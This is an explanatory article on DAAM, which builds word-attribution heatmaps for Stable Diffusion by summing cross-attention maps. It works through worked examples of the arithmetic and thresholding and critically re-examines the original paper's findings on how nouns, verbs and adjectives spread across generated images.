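# Word heatmaps from summed cross-attention in Stable Diffusion

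## How a prompt reaches the image in Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion is a family of neural networks that turn a written description, called a prompt, into an image. Stability AI released the first version in 2022 along with its weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone could therefore run the model and record its internal computations, which the owners of comparable systems such as DALL-E 2 and Imagen did not allow at the time.

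At many points in its computation, Stable Diffusion scores each location of the unfinished image against each word of the prompt. The scores determine how much of each word's information enters at that location. Plotted as a picture, the scores for "hat" tend to be high where a hat appears. A word heatmap adds up thousands of these plots for a single word. Researchers read such heatmaps as attribution, a claim about which parts of an output a given part of the input influenced, but whether that reading is justified depends first on what the scores are.

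*What the DAAM* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced DAAM, the best-known method for drawing word heatmaps, and illustrated it with an image generated from the prompt "monkey with hat walking". This section uses the same prompt to explain how Stable Diffusion turns text into an image.

### The latent grid

Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, a design from *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). Training a diffusion model means adding random noise to images and teaching a network to estimate that noise. The trained network can then generate an image by starting from pure noise and removing it bit by bit. Most of the data in a digital photograph encodes detail that people barely notice, and a diffusion model that works on pixels uses a great deal of computation on it. Rombach and colleagues therefore trained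 a separate network, an autoencoder, whose first half compresses an image into a small grid of numbers and whose second half, the decoder, turns the grid back into pixels. The diffusion takes place on this grid, which is what "latent" refers to.

According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card*, which describes the version that Tang and colleagues studied, the autoencoder shrinks each side of the image by a factor of eight and keeps four numbers at every location. A 512×512 image with three colour values per pixel becomes a 64×64×4 grid, which reduces 786,432 numbers to 16,384. Heatmaps are possible because the grid keeps the image's two-dimensional layout, so that its top left corner corresponds to the top left corner of the picture.

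### From words to vectors

A separate network, the text encoder, processes the prompt. Stable Diffusion 2 uses OpenCLIP, which had already been trained to match pictures with captions and stayed fixed during the image model's training. The encoder first splits the prompt into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of rarer words; "monkey", "with", "hat" and "walking" are one token each. It adds a start token before the prompt and an end token after it, then fills the remaining places up to a fixed length with padding tokens. It outputs one vector, a long list of numbers, for each token.

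The encoder works from left to right, so a token's vector can depend on earlier tokens but not later ones. The start token comes first, so its vector is the same for every prompt and holds nothing about monkeys or hats. As Chefer, Alaluf and colleagues (2023) point out in *Attend-and-Excite*, the vector for "cat" in the prompt "a yellow bowl and a blue cat" contains information from "blue". The vector for "walking" likewise has "monkey" and "hat" mixed into it, so a heatmap for "walking" is strictly a heatmap for that mixture.

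The end token can take in information from the whole prompt. In *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2024) swapped the end tokens within 1,000 pairs of prompts in Stable Diffusion 1.5. The images tended to match the prompt that supplied the end token, especially in the shapes of objects, although some information from the ordinary words still came through. So part of what the word "monkey" contributes may reach the image through the end token, which the heatmap for "monkey" does not include.

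Padding has little effect on the image, at least in version 2. Language models mask padding out of the computation, but image models usually leave it in. *Padding Tone* (2025) reports that when the padding vectors were replaced with vectors from an empty prompt, Stable Diffusion 2 produced images that hardly differed as a group from the normal ones. Their distance on KID, a standard measure, was 0.02, compared with 31.09 when the padding was kept and the words were blanked out.

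From this point on, the text vectors do not change, and the image model uses the same ones at every step. Stable Diffusion 3 and other newer models instead update the text and image vectors together.

### The denoising loop

Generation begins with a 64×64 grid of random numbers. A network called the U-Net takes this grid, the number of the current step and the text vectors, and returns an estimate of the noise in the grid. A short formula, the sampler, removes some of that noise, and the resulting grid goes back into the U-Net. Tang and colleagues ran 30 of these denoising steps per image, and Yi and colleagues ran 50. After the last step, the decoder turns the grid into the picture.

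Each step in fact needs two estimates, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt, which the sampler combines as

estimate = ε(empty) + w · [ε(prompt) − ε(empty)]

where ε stands for the U-Net's output and w for a number that the user sets. Any w above 1 exaggerates whatever difference the prompt makes. Tang and colleagues left it at the default of 7.5. Only the estimate with the prompt involves scores for the prompt's words.

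The U-Net is named for its shape. Its first half shrinks the grid in stages and its second half enlarges it again, so some layers can work on the broad composition and others on detail. The cross-attention layers in Stable Diffusion operate on grids with 64, 32, 16 and 8 locations to a side. Each location on the coarsest grid covers 64×64 pixels of the final image, which might hold the monkey's entire hat, while each location on the finest grid covers 8×8 pixels, which might hold a bit of the brim.

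### Cross-attention at one location

The text enters the U-Net through its cross-attention layers. At such a layer, every location of the grid has a vector that describes the state of the image there. The layer multiplies this vector by a matrix of learned weights to obtain a query. It multiplies each token's vector by two further matrices to obtain a key and a value. The keys serve to work out how well a token matches a location, and the values are what the location receives. With all queries stacked as the rows of a matrix Q, and keys and values as the rows of K and V, the layer computes

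A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d), output = AV

where d is the length of a query or key. The product QKᵀ holds one number for every pair of location and token, and the number is large when query and key point in similar directions. Dividing by √d keeps these numbers moderate when the vectors are long. The softmax then works on one location at a time: it raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that all weights are positive and the weights at a location sum to 1.

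This example uses one location on the monkey's back, three tokens and vectors of length four, so √d = 2. The numbers are invented and real vectors are much longer, but the arithmetic is the same. The query is (2, 1, 0, 1).

| Token | Key | Query · key | Divided by √d | e to that power | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | (3, 1, 0, 1) | 8 | 4.0 | 54.60 | 0.858 |
| monkey | (1, 1, 2, 1) | 4 | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.116 |
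| hat | (0, 0, 3, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.026 |

The location receives 0.858 of the start token's value vector, 0.116 of the one for "monkey" and 0.026 of the one for "hat". If the start token matched slightly less well and its scaled score dropped from 4 to 3, the weights would become 0.690, 0.254 and 0.057. The weight of "monkey" would more than double, even though neither its key nor the query had changed. The ratio between "monkey" and "hat" would remain about 4.5 to 1.

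Words compete in the sense that each token's weight at a location is a share of the total for the whole prompt, so it can rise because another token's weight has fallen. The start token has by far the largest share. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, Yi and colleagues found that its weight, averaged over locations and prompts, stayed above 0.9 at every stage of generation, leaving less than a tenth for all the other tokens combined. Since the start token holds no information about the prompt, they concluded that it mainly scales the other tokens' weights up or down. Chefer and colleagues noticed the same imbalance, and dropped the start token and rescaled the remaining weights before using them.

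A token can have a large attention weight and still change an image location very little, because the location receives the weight multiplied by the token's value vector, and the entries of that vector may be close to zero.

Self-attention layers come before the cross-attention layers in the U-Net. They use the same formula, but their keys and values come from the image grid, as the queries do, so each location draws on other locations instead of on words. Marcos-Manchón, Alcover-Couso and colleagues (2024) explain in *Open-Vocabulary Attention Maps with Token Optimization for Semantic Segmentation in Diffusion Models* that self-attention weights group locations that belong to the same object. The weights don't show which word corresponds to that object.

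### Many maps for one word

On a 16×16 grid, the matrix A has 256 rows, one per location, and one column per token. Reshaping the column for "hat" into a 16×16 square gives that token's cross-attention map, which contains its attention weight at each location.

Each row of A sums to 1, but the column totals are not fixed, so a word can have small weights everywhere. Chefer and colleagues connect this with a familiar failure in which the model leaves out something in the prompt. For the yellow bowl and the blue cat, Stable Diffusion drew the bowl but not the cat. The neglected word still has a map, because every token has one. When a frog was missing from one of their images, the map for "frog" highlighted irrelevant regions. Scaling each map to its own brightest point makes the neglect hard to spot, because faint and strong maps then look alike.

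Each word has many such maps. The U-Net contains several cross-attention layers, some with grids of different sizes. Each layer has several attention heads, which run the whole computation in parallel with separate matrices and so produce separate weights. The model computes new maps at each denoising step, because the grid has changed and so have the queries. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (Park, Ko and colleagues, 2026) counts 128 cross-attention heads across all layers of Stable Diffusion v1. Over 50 steps, that makes 6,400 maps for "hat" alone, the smallest with 64 weights and the largest with 4,096.

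The maps vary from step to step, but they take shape early. Yi and colleagues averaged the maps over all layers at each of 50 steps and compared their outlines with those in the finished image. The outlines became similar early on, and in one of their examples the maps had recognisable shapes after about ten steps, when most of the texture was still missing. Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, had already noticed that cross-attention maps in Google's Imagen model follow the layout of the image, with the pixels of a bear giving more weight to the word "bear".

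### Masks and overlap

Researchers want to measure how well a map "follows the layout" rather than judge it by eye. No record exists of which pixels a word influenced, so they usually compare the map with the visible outline of the object that the word names. *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) cautions that attention maps are a useful signal for attribution but not true object masks. A good match with an outline supports the attribution without proving it.

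A segmentation mask is a grid the size of the image that marks each pixel as belonging to an object or not. Tang and colleagues drew theirs by hand in Photoshop, one for every countable noun visible in the image. Park and colleagues took theirs from another neural network, Grounded-SAM, so their scores measure agreement with that network's estimate of where the animal is. The heatmap must also be converted to a mask, using a threshold above which pixels count as part of the word. The threshold is a chosen fraction of the heatmap's maximum.

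The usual measure of agreement between two masks is intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels in both masks divided by the number in at least one of them. Suppose the hand-drawn mask of a hat covers 10,000 pixels and the mask from the heatmap covers 12,000, with 8,000 in common. The union is 10,000 + 12,000 − 8,000 = 14,000 pixels, and the IoU is 8,000/14,000, or 0.57. IoU ranges from 0 for masks that share no pixels to 1 for identical masks. Marking too many pixels lowers the score, as does marking too few, so a mask covering the whole 512×512 image would score only 0.04 even though it contains every pixel of the hat.

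Mean IoU, or mIoU, is the average IoU over many pairs of masks, and papers often report it on a scale of 0 to 100. If the monkey in the same picture covers 60,000 pixels, its heatmap mask covers 50,000 and the two overlap on 45,000, then its IoU is 45,000/65,000, or 0.69, and the mIoU for the two words is 63. Pooling all the pixels before dividing would give 67, because the monkey would count for more than the hat. Tang and colleagues average over mask pairs, so a small object counts as much as a large one. Other studies average over object classes, so their figures are not directly comparable.

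IoU also requires an object with an outline, such as a monkey or a hat. It is hard to say which pixels a mask for "walking" should contain.

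## How DAAM builds one heatmap per word

Tang and colleagues designed DAAM (diffusion attentive attribution maps) to find which parts of an image each word influences most. Hertz and colleagues had looked at separate cross-attention maps in Imagen but had not combined them into one map per word. Although the mask for "walking" is a problem, DAAM produces the word's heatmap by the same steps as for "monkey" or "hat", because none of those steps requires an outline.

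For a given word, such as "hat", DAAM ranks the locations in the image by how strongly the word affected them. One could also start from a location, such as a patch of the monkey's forehead, and rank the words by how strongly they affected it. The same attention weights are relevant to both rankings, but the way DAAM scales its heatmaps suits only the first.

### Why not gradients or perturbation

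Attribution methods for neural networks mostly rely on gradients or on perturbation, and Tang and colleagues considered both before turning to attention.

A gradient measures how much an output number would change if an input number changed very slightly. Programs usually compute gradients by backpropagation, which works backwards through the network from one output number and finds its sensitivity to every input in a single pass. One pass is enough for an image classifier when the output of interest is a single score, such as the score for "cat", because it shows which input pixels mattered to that score. Stable Diffusion has many output numbers, so Tang and colleagues count one backward pass for every pixel at every denoising step, which they call intractable. A 512×512 image with 30 steps would need 262,144 × 30, or about 7.9 million passes. Even one pass per location of the 64×64 latent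 grid at each step would add up to 122,880 passes.

Perturbation means changing the input slightly, running the model again and comparing the outputs. When Tang and colleagues tried this in pilot experiments, even minor changes led to significantly different images. They give no measurements, but a later study of gender bias, *Stable Diffusion Exposed* (Wu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2023), supports the observation. The study generated images from prompts that differed in a single word, such as "person", "woman" or "man", and started each set of three from the same noise. It measured structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images. For prompts from one collection of captions, the "person" and "woman" images from Stable Diffusion 2.0 averaged 0.543, and the "person" and "man" images 0.571. The surroundings also changed, including the musical instruments people played and the layout of the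 scene.

A map of the differences between two such pictures would highlight areas far beyond the person. That is fair in one sense, since the swapped word caused all the changes. But Tang and colleagues wanted to explain the parts of a single image, and the map would only show how two images differ.

Attention weights require neither a second image nor a backward pass. Stable Diffusion computes them anyway, and they all lie between 0 and 1. Tang and colleagues also had a precedent from language models, where Clark and colleagues found in 2019 that attention indicates which words matter. Their limitations section acknowledges that Serrano and Smith, also in 2019, found that ranking attention weights by gradient often predicts the weights' effects better than ranking them by size. Tang and colleagues answer that using gradients is not feasible here, which leaves attention as the most feasible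 method. But feasibility is not a reason to expect the size of a weight to be a better guide to influence in an image model than in a language model.

### Recording, enlarging and adding the maps

DAAM needs no training. It saves the attention weights from the cross-attention layers while Stable Diffusion generates an image. Tang and colleagues write each weight as F[x, y, ℓ, k], where x and y give the location on the layer's grid, ℓ is the attention head and k is the word. Each layer has a separate array F at each denoising step. A down arrow marks arrays from the half of the U-Net that shrinks the grid, and an up arrow marks those from the half that enlarges it.

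The maps come in several sizes, so the program next enlarges them all to a common size. It uses bicubic interpolation, a standard way of resizing photographs. This method computes each new value from the sixteen nearest old ones, which avoids visible blocks. Tang and colleagues describe the common size as that of the original image, but their formula writes it as w and h, the symbols they also use for the latent grid.

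Enlarging a map this way relies on each location on the coarse grid corresponding to the square of pixels at the same place in the finished picture. Tang and colleagues justify this by the "fully convolutional nature" of the U-Net and the autoencoder. A convolution computes each new value from a small neighbourhood of old ones, so information stays roughly where it is. But the U-Net's self-attention layers let any location draw on any other. Information from the word "hat" that enters at one spot can therefore move to another in a later layer, and the heatmap records only where it entered.

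The third step is to add everything up. With F̃ for an enlarged map, i for the layer, j for the denoising step and ℓ for the attention head, the heatmap of word k at pixel (x, y) is

D_k[x, y] = Σ_i Σ_j Σ_ℓ ( F̃↓[x, y] + F̃↑[x, y] )

where each F̃ is the one for that layer, step, attention head and word. Tang and colleagues do not state how many maps go into the sum. Stable Diffusion v1 has 128 cross-attention heads by the count of Park and colleagues, so at the 30 steps that Tang and colleagues used, the arithmetic gives 128 × 30 = 3,840 maps per token. The number for DAAM itself may be somewhat lower. When Tang and colleagues compared layers by resolution, they listed grids of 16, 32 and 64 locations to a side but not the coarsest grid, with 8.

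The weights at each location add up to 1 over all tokens, and interpolation preserves this total. At every pixel, the heatmaps D_k of all tokens, including the start, end and padding tokens, therefore add up to the number of maps. Their values can be much larger than 1, so they are not probabilities. With 3,840 maps, a value of 38.4 means that the word received 1 per cent of the attention at that pixel, averaged over all maps.

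Finally, a threshold turns the heatmap into a mask:

mask_k[x, y] = 1 if D_k[x, y] ≥ τ · max D_k, and 0 otherwise

Here max D_k is the highest value in the same word's heatmap, and τ is a number between 0 and 1. Tang and colleagues tried 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 for τ and settled on 0.4, which gave the masks that best matched their hand-drawn ones. The mask is optional. For display, they lay the unthresholded heatmap over the image in colour.

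### A worked example

Suppose the U-Net had only two cross-attention layers, each with one attention head, and generation took a single step. The first layer works on a 2×2 grid and the second on a 4×4 grid. The weights for "hat" on the 2×2 grid are 0.20 and 0.08 in the top row and 0.04 and 0.04 in the bottom row. To enlarge this map to 4×4, we copy each value into a 2×2 block. Bicubic interpolation would blend the values at the borders, but copying keeps the sums easy.

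| | Coarse map, enlarged | Fine map | Sum | Mask at τ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.20, 0.20, 0.08, 0.08 | 0.02, 0.10, 0.06, 0.01 | 0.22, 0.30, 0.14, 0.09 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| Row 2 | 0.20, 0.20, 0.08, 0.08 | 0.06, 0.20, 0.14, 0.02 | 0.26, 0.40, 0.22, 0.10 | 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| Row 3 | 0.04, 0.04, 0.04, 0.04 | 0.01, 0.04, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.05, 0.08, 0.06, 0.05 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Row 4 | 0.04, 0.04, 0.04, 0.04 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

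The highest sum is 0.40, so with τ = 0.4 a location needs at least 0.16 to count as part of the hat. Five locations reach that value. Lowering τ to 0.3 would reduce the threshold to 0.12 and add the third location in the top row, while raising τ to 0.5 would keep the same five locations.

The top left corner is in the mask, even though the fine layer's weight for "hat" there is only 0.02, because the coarse layer has a single weight for the corner and its three neighbours. In the real model, one location on a 16×16 grid covers 32×32 pixels of the image, so low resolution alone can make a heatmap spill over the edge of a small object.

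In the first version of their paper, from October 2022, Tang and colleagues handled coarse maps differently. They divided each weight evenly among the locations in its block, so that enlarging a map left its total unchanged. (They mentioned bicubic interpolation as an option for smoother maps.) In the example, this division would shrink the coarse values to a quarter. The highest sum would be 0.25, the bar would be 0.10, and the top left corner, now at 0.07, would drop out of the mask. The difference is larger in Stable Diffusion, where a weight on a 16×16 grid would count for one sixteenth as much per pixel as the same weight on a 64×64 grid. Under the published formula, the two count the same. The choice affects how sharp a heatmap looks, but they do not explain why they changed it.

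### What the software documentation adds

Tang and colleagues released DAAM as a Python package that works with Diffusers, a widely used library for running image generators. According to the package's documentation, a user generates an image inside a tracing block, which records the attention weights through hooks, small pieces of code that run whenever a chosen part of the network runs. The program then computes a global heatmap for the prompt and, from that, the heatmap for a requested word such as "dog". A command-line version saves the image, the random seed and the heatmaps for the prompt's words as files. DAAM also supports Stable Diffusion XL, a later and larger model in the same family.

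The paper and the README, the package's introductory guide, both leave three choices unspecified. One is which cross-attention layers the hooks attach to, which determines whether the 8×8 maps are included in the sum.

The formula doesn't specify how to treat a word that the text encoder splits into several tokens, because it has one index k for words, as if every word were a single token. For a word with two tokens, adding their maps would give the same mask as averaging them, because the threshold depends only on the heatmap's own maximum. Taking the larger value at each pixel would give a different mask, so anyone who compares heatmaps for rare words has to check the source code.

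The last question is whether the heatmap includes attention weights from the U-Net's empty-prompt estimate, which is used for guidance. Those weights have nothing to do with hats, and including them would add a background to the heatmap. A sensible implementation leaves them out, but it isn't clear from the equations or the README whether DAAM does.

Users have run into other limits. In spring 2024, the open issues in the code's GitHub repository, hosted by the castorini account, included a January 2023 request for non-square images. Users had also asked for a way to pass in ready-made text vectors instead of a written prompt, and for heatmaps of the start and end tokens, which would show some of the attention that heatmaps for the ordinary words leave out.

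### Adding every attention head equally

The published formula adds the attention maps without weighting them. This applies to every head, whether its attention follows the hat closely or spreads over the whole picture, and to every step, from the first, when the grid is nearly all noise, to the last.

DAAM treats all attention heads equally, but heads with larger attention weights have more effect on the heatmap. If the weights for "hat" reach 0.20 in one head and 0.02 in another, the first has ten times as much effect, whether or not it locates the hat any better. A model with more attention heads on coarse grids will also tend to have blurrier heatmaps.

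Attention heads with flat maps especially distort the masks, because they make them larger. If the example had a third map with a weight of 0.12 everywhere, every sum would rise by 0.12. The ranking of the locations and the differences between them would stay the same. But the highest value would rise to 0.52 and the bar to 0.208, so the mask would grow from five locations to eight, the entire top half of the image. With a flat weight of 0.30, the mask would cover all sixteen locations. A broad mask can therefore mean that the word affected a large area, or only that some attention heads gave every location the same weight.

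An advantage of the simple sum is that it has nothing to tune apart from τ, so nobody can adjust it until the heatmaps look right. Tang and colleagues also found that leaving out layers or steps made the masks worse. They did not test leaving out individual attention heads, which they always added together, and the formula in the 2022 version did not list the heads separately.

### Leaving out the value vectors

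DAAM uses the attention weights but not the value vectors they multiply, so it can attribute a location to a word that added almost nothing there.

Leaving out the value vectors has a limited effect on the heatmap. A token's value vector is computed only from the text vectors, which don't change during generation, so within one attention head it is the same at every location and every step. Multiplying that head's attention map by the vector's length would make the whole map brighter or darker without changing its shape. Within a single head, ranking locations by attention weight therefore also ranks them by the size of the token's contribution.

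The problem arises when DAAM adds maps from different attention heads. Suppose that in the worked example the value vector for "hat" is ten times as long in the fine layer as in the coarse one. Weighting the maps by vector length then divides the coarse values by ten relative to the fine ones. The highest sum becomes 0.22 and the threshold 0.088, and only three locations remain in the mask: the second in the top row and the second and third in the row below. The two that drop out were in the mask mainly because of the coarse layer, where "hat" contributed little to the output.

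Comparisons between words have the same problem. If "hat" has a weight of 0.20 and a value vector of length 0.5, the size of its contribution is 0.10. If "monkey" has a weight of 0.05 at the same location and a value vector of length 5, its contribution is 0.25, which is two and a half times as large with a quarter of the attention. Even a map corrected for this would show only what each word adds to the U-Net at one layer, and whether that contribution changes the finished picture is a separate, causal question.

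### Scaling each heatmap to its own maximum

Both the mask and the usual coloured display are scaled to the heatmap's own highest value. If every weight for "hat" in the worked example were a hundred times smaller, the highest sum would be 0.004, the threshold would be 0.0016, and the mask would contain the same five locations. The mask is never empty, even for a word that had no effect on the image, because the pixel with the highest value always passes the threshold.

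Scaling each heatmap separately can hide how weak a word's attention is. In a set of heatmaps for pairs of words, Tang and colleagues show a map for a comma that is bright across much of the image, and they note in the caption that its absolute magnitude is weak. They scaled each map separately to study where a word's attention falls, which is reasonable for that purpose. The unscaled sums can still be used to compare strength. They add up to the same total at every pixel, so dividing them by the number of maps gives each word's average share of the attention, which can be compared between a comma and a noun.

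The 2022 version shows how easily the two readings get mixed up. Tang and colleagues generated 500 images from captions and measured each word's "intensity", the proportion of the image where its heatmap exceeded 0.4 of its own maximum. Punctuation and conjunctions such as "and" scored highest, covering 37 to 44 per cent of the image, while numerals and determiners such as "the" covered 16 to 19 per cent and all other kinds of word 28 to 32 per cent. They concluded that punctuation and conjunctions influence the image most. But this measures area, so a faint, even map scores high. In the 2023 paper, they say more cautiously that punctuation attends broadly and may have little meaning.

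The low coverage figure for numerals likewise does not establish that they receive little attention. Tang and colleagues suspected that it reflected Stable Diffusion's poor handling of numbers. They gave the example of the prompt "two open laptops on a small round table", for which the model drew four laptops. The heatmaps highlighted the laptops and the table, but Tang and colleagues saw nothing attributed to "two". A word can have a small mask because it receives little attention or because its heatmap has a single high peak, and the coverage figures do not distinguish these cases. If the highest sum in the worked example rose from 0.40 to 1.00 and everything else stayed the same, "hat" would receive more attention in total, but its mask would shrink from five locations to one.

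## How nouns, verbs and adjectives spread across an image

A word like "walking" has no correct outline, but its heatmap can be laid over the heatmap for "monkey" to see which extends further. Tang and colleagues made this kind of comparison for thousands of word pairs to find out how a prompt's grammar relates to the areas its words highlight. They expected, for instance, that a noun's heatmap would contain the heatmap for an adjective describing it.

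A grammatical relation joins a governing word to a dependent word. In "red car", the noun "car" governs "red". In "a woman eats a pizza", the verb "eats" governs its subject, "woman", and its object, "pizza". Tang and colleagues drew 1,000 random captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with human-written captions, and used the program CoreNLP to find the relations in each caption. They generated one image per caption and a heatmap for every word. The ten most common relations yielded 8,000 word pairs.

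They then turned the heatmaps into masks. They do not state the threshold τ for this study, but it was presumably 0.4, which had worked best for nouns.

### Which mask contains the other

IoU measures how similar two masks are, but it can't show whether one contains the other. A mask wholly inside another three times its size has an IoU of 0.33 with it, and so do two equally large masks that share half their area. Tang and colleagues therefore also calculated, for each dependent word and the word that governs it, what share of each word's mask lies inside the other's.

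In an image of a woman eating pizza at a table, the mask for "pizza" might cover 20,000 pixels. The mask for "eats" might cover 50,000, including her mouth, her hands and the near side of the pizza, with 15,000 of those pixels also in the pizza mask. Then 15,000/20,000, or 75 per cent, of the object's mask lies inside the verb's, but only 15,000/50,000, or 30 per cent, of the verb's mask lies inside the object's. The IoU is 15,000/55,000, or 0.27. When the two shares differ by more than 10 points on average, Tang and colleagues call the word with the more inclusive mask dominant, which in this example is "eats".

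The table gives their averages as percentages. In each example, the dependent word comes first.

| Relation | Example | Dependent word's mask inside governing word's | Governing word's mask inside dependent word's | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object and verb | pizza, eats | 75.6 | 46.3 | 55.4 (misprint) |
| Subject and verb | woman, eats | 76.4 | 63.9 | 52.2 |
| Noun after "of" | oranges, pile | 73.5 | 57.9 | 47.5 |
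| Adjective and noun | red, car | 62.4 | 77.6 | 51.1 |
| Clause describing a noun | eating, woman | 67.4 | 79.3 | 55.4 |
| Preposition and noun | on, table | 51.7 | 58.1 | 36.9 |
| Article and noun | the, table | 54.8 | 52.2 | 35.0 |
| Nouns joined by "and" | dog, cat | 58.0 | 56.1 | 38.2 |
| Punctuation | full stop, eats | 68.2 | 70.0 | 49.5 |
| Compound noun | ice, cream | 71.3 | 71.5 | 51.1 |
| All related pairs | | 62.3 | 62.0 | 43.4 |
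| Unrelated pairs | | 65.1 | 66.1 | 47.5 |
| Coreferent words | his, man | 84.8 | 77.4 | 66.6 |

Coreferent words refer to the same thing, as "man" and "his" do in "a man and his dog".

The mIoU for verbs and objects must be wrong. The union of two masks is at least as large as either mask, so the IoU can't exceed either share, and one of the shares is only 46.3. The printed value is also identical to the one for clauses describing a noun. For a single pair, the two shares fix the IoU exactly:

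1/IoU = 1/(first share) + 1/(second share) − 1

The formula is only approximate when applied to averages, but in the other twelve rows it gives values 0.4 to 4.4 points above the printed mIoU. It gives 40.3 for verbs and objects, so the true figure is probably between 36 and 40. The misprinted 55.4 would put verbs and objects among the most similar pairs in the table, while 40 would put them below unrelated words.

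### The reading by Tang and colleagues

Verbs dominate both their subjects and their objects. Tang and colleagues suggest that a verb places its subject and object in their surroundings, so its heatmap covers the woman, the pizza and some of the scene around them. They also find the result for "of" intuitive, because many of these phrases are like "pile of oranges", where the pile contains the oranges.

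An adjective's mask tends to extend beyond the noun it modifies, which Tang and colleagues did not expect. About 78 per cent of a noun's mask lies inside its adjective's mask, but only 62 per cent of the adjective's mask lies inside the noun's. In an image of a red car, for example, the mask for "red" tends to cover most of the car and a good deal of the area outside it. Tang and colleagues attribute this to what they call feature entanglement, the blending of an object's features with those of other objects or the scene.

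Articles and punctuation show no dominance, and the paper suggests that these tokens carry little meaning and attend broadly across the image. This explanation fits punctuation better than articles. A broad mask for "the" would contain most of its noun's mask, but it contains only 52 per cent, and articles have the lowest mIoU in the table. In the October 2022 version of the paper, determiners such as "the" also had some of the smallest masks.

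Coreferent words, such as "man" and "his" when both refer to the same person, have by far the most similar masks. The December 2022 preprint by Tang and colleagues describes this as attention to the same referent, and the published paper goes further and says it indicates coreference resolution, which means working out that "his" refers to the man. The overlap alone can't establish that, because a pronoun usually follows its noun and the text encoder works from left to right. The vector for "his" may therefore already contain much of the information about "man" before the image model receives it.

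### Unrelated words overlap too

The masks of grammatically related words don't generally overlap more than those of unrelated words. The average mIoU is 43.4 for related pairs and 47.5 for unrelated pairs. An adjective and its noun overlap only 3.6 points more than unrelated words do, and a subject and its verb overlap 4.7 points more. Only coreferent words overlap far more than unrelated words, by 19 points.

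The baseline overlap between unrelated words is surprisingly high, with about 65 per cent of each mask lying inside the other. If two masks each covered 30 per cent of an image and were placed independently, only about 30 per cent of each would lie inside the other, and the IoU would be about 0.18. The masks of most words must therefore concentrate in the same parts of the image.

Competition with the start token may be one reason. The start token takes a large share of the attention, and where that share drops, the shares of all the other tokens can rise together. If the start token tends to lose attention where there is an object, every word's heatmap will be brighter there, even those of words unrelated to the object. Tang and colleagues did not test this or say how they chose the unrelated pairs.

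The text vectors are another reason. *Text Embedding is Not All You Need* (2024) reports that the more similar two words' text vectors are, the more similar their cross-attention maps become, since two tokens with the same vector would have the same weight at every location. But words with similar vectors need not be grammatically related. The paper argues that cross-attention maps can therefore fail to reflect the grammar of a prompt, even though the text encoder's self-attention gives higher scores to grammatically related words. Its method adjusts the image grid during generation until the similarities between cross-attention maps resemble those self-attention scores. The low average for related pairs in the table is consistent with little of the grammar reaching the cross-attention maps without this adjustment.

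A noun's map can also contain traces of other words. *Data-Driven Loss Functions for Inference-Time Optimization in Text-to-Image* (2025) describes a classifier that takes the cross-attention maps of two objects and predicts their spatial relation, such as "left of". The two nouns' maps contained traces of the relation word in the prompt, which the classifier could use as a shortcut. To prevent this, the same image was paired with prompts containing different relation words during training, and the label was always the relation visible in the image. Some of the overlap between words' heatmaps may come from this mixing.

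### Dominance and the size of the masks

For a single pair of words, dominance depends only on which mask is larger. Each share is the number of pixels the two masks have in common, divided by the size of one of the masks. In the pizza example, the shares are 75 and 30 per cent, and their ratio of 2.5 is the ratio of the mask sizes, 50,000 to 20,000. Randomly placed masks of different sizes would show the same kind of imbalance if they overlapped.

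As a rough estimate from dividing the average shares in the table, a verb's mask is about 1.6 times as large as its object's and 1.2 times as large as its subject's, and an adjective's mask is about 1.2 times as large as its noun's. Tang and colleagues report that the imbalances above 10 points are statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the result doesn't show that grammar causes the difference in size.

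The row for clauses that describe a noun suggests that verbs have larger masks than the nouns around them whichever word governs the other, so grammar in that sense doesn't seem to explain the imbalance. In "a woman eats a pizza", the verb governs "woman". In "a woman eating a pizza", "woman" governs the verb, although the scene is the same. If the governing word tended to have the larger mask, "woman" should have the larger one in the second phrase. But in such clauses the verb's mask is still larger, covering 79.3 per cent of the noun's mask, while the noun's mask covers 67.4 per cent of the verb's.

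Nouns also refer to things of different sizes. People in everyday photographs eat, hold and throw things mostly smaller than themselves, so the object of a verb will often have a small mask, which nearly any other word in the caption would dominate. This would explain why the imbalance is more than twice as large for objects (29 points) as for subjects (12 points). Across all words, the difference between nouns and verbs seems to be smaller. In the October 2022 version, which enlarged coarse maps differently, the masks of nouns, verbs and adjectives were similar in size on average.

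One could separate these explanations by comparing each verb with other nouns in its caption. If, in "a woman eats a pizza near a window", the mask for "eats" contained as much of the window's mask as of the pizza's, after adjusting for their sizes, then the verb would have a broad mask but no special connection with its object. The row for unrelated pairs can't be used to test this because it pools all kinds of words, which averages out the differences in mask size between verbs, nouns and articles.

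### How the threshold can enlarge a mask

The threshold can make an adjective appear to spread even when its attention in the background is no stronger than the noun's. Suppose "rusty" and "shovel" each receive 2 per cent of the attention at a spot on a shed wall, while on the shovel "shovel" peaks at 8 per cent and "rusty" at 4 per cent. With τ = 0.4, a location must reach 40 per cent of a word's peak to be included in its mask, which is 3.2 per cent for "shovel" but only 1.6 per cent for "rusty". The spot on the wall is therefore in the mask for "rusty" but not the one for "shovel". With τ = 0.6, it would be in neither.

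A weak peak therefore produces a broad mask, and adjectives might well have weaker peaks than nouns. In "red car", the vector for "car" already contains some information about "red", so the model can draw a red car with little attention on "red". The vector for "red" is the same whatever noun follows, so nothing in it ties it to the car.

Tang and colleagues tried several thresholds when they compared heatmaps with hand-drawn masks, but they report the grammar results for only one. They could have avoided the threshold by measuring what proportion of a word's total attention falls outside the object it describes. That would show whether "red" has a larger share of its attention on the street than "car" does.

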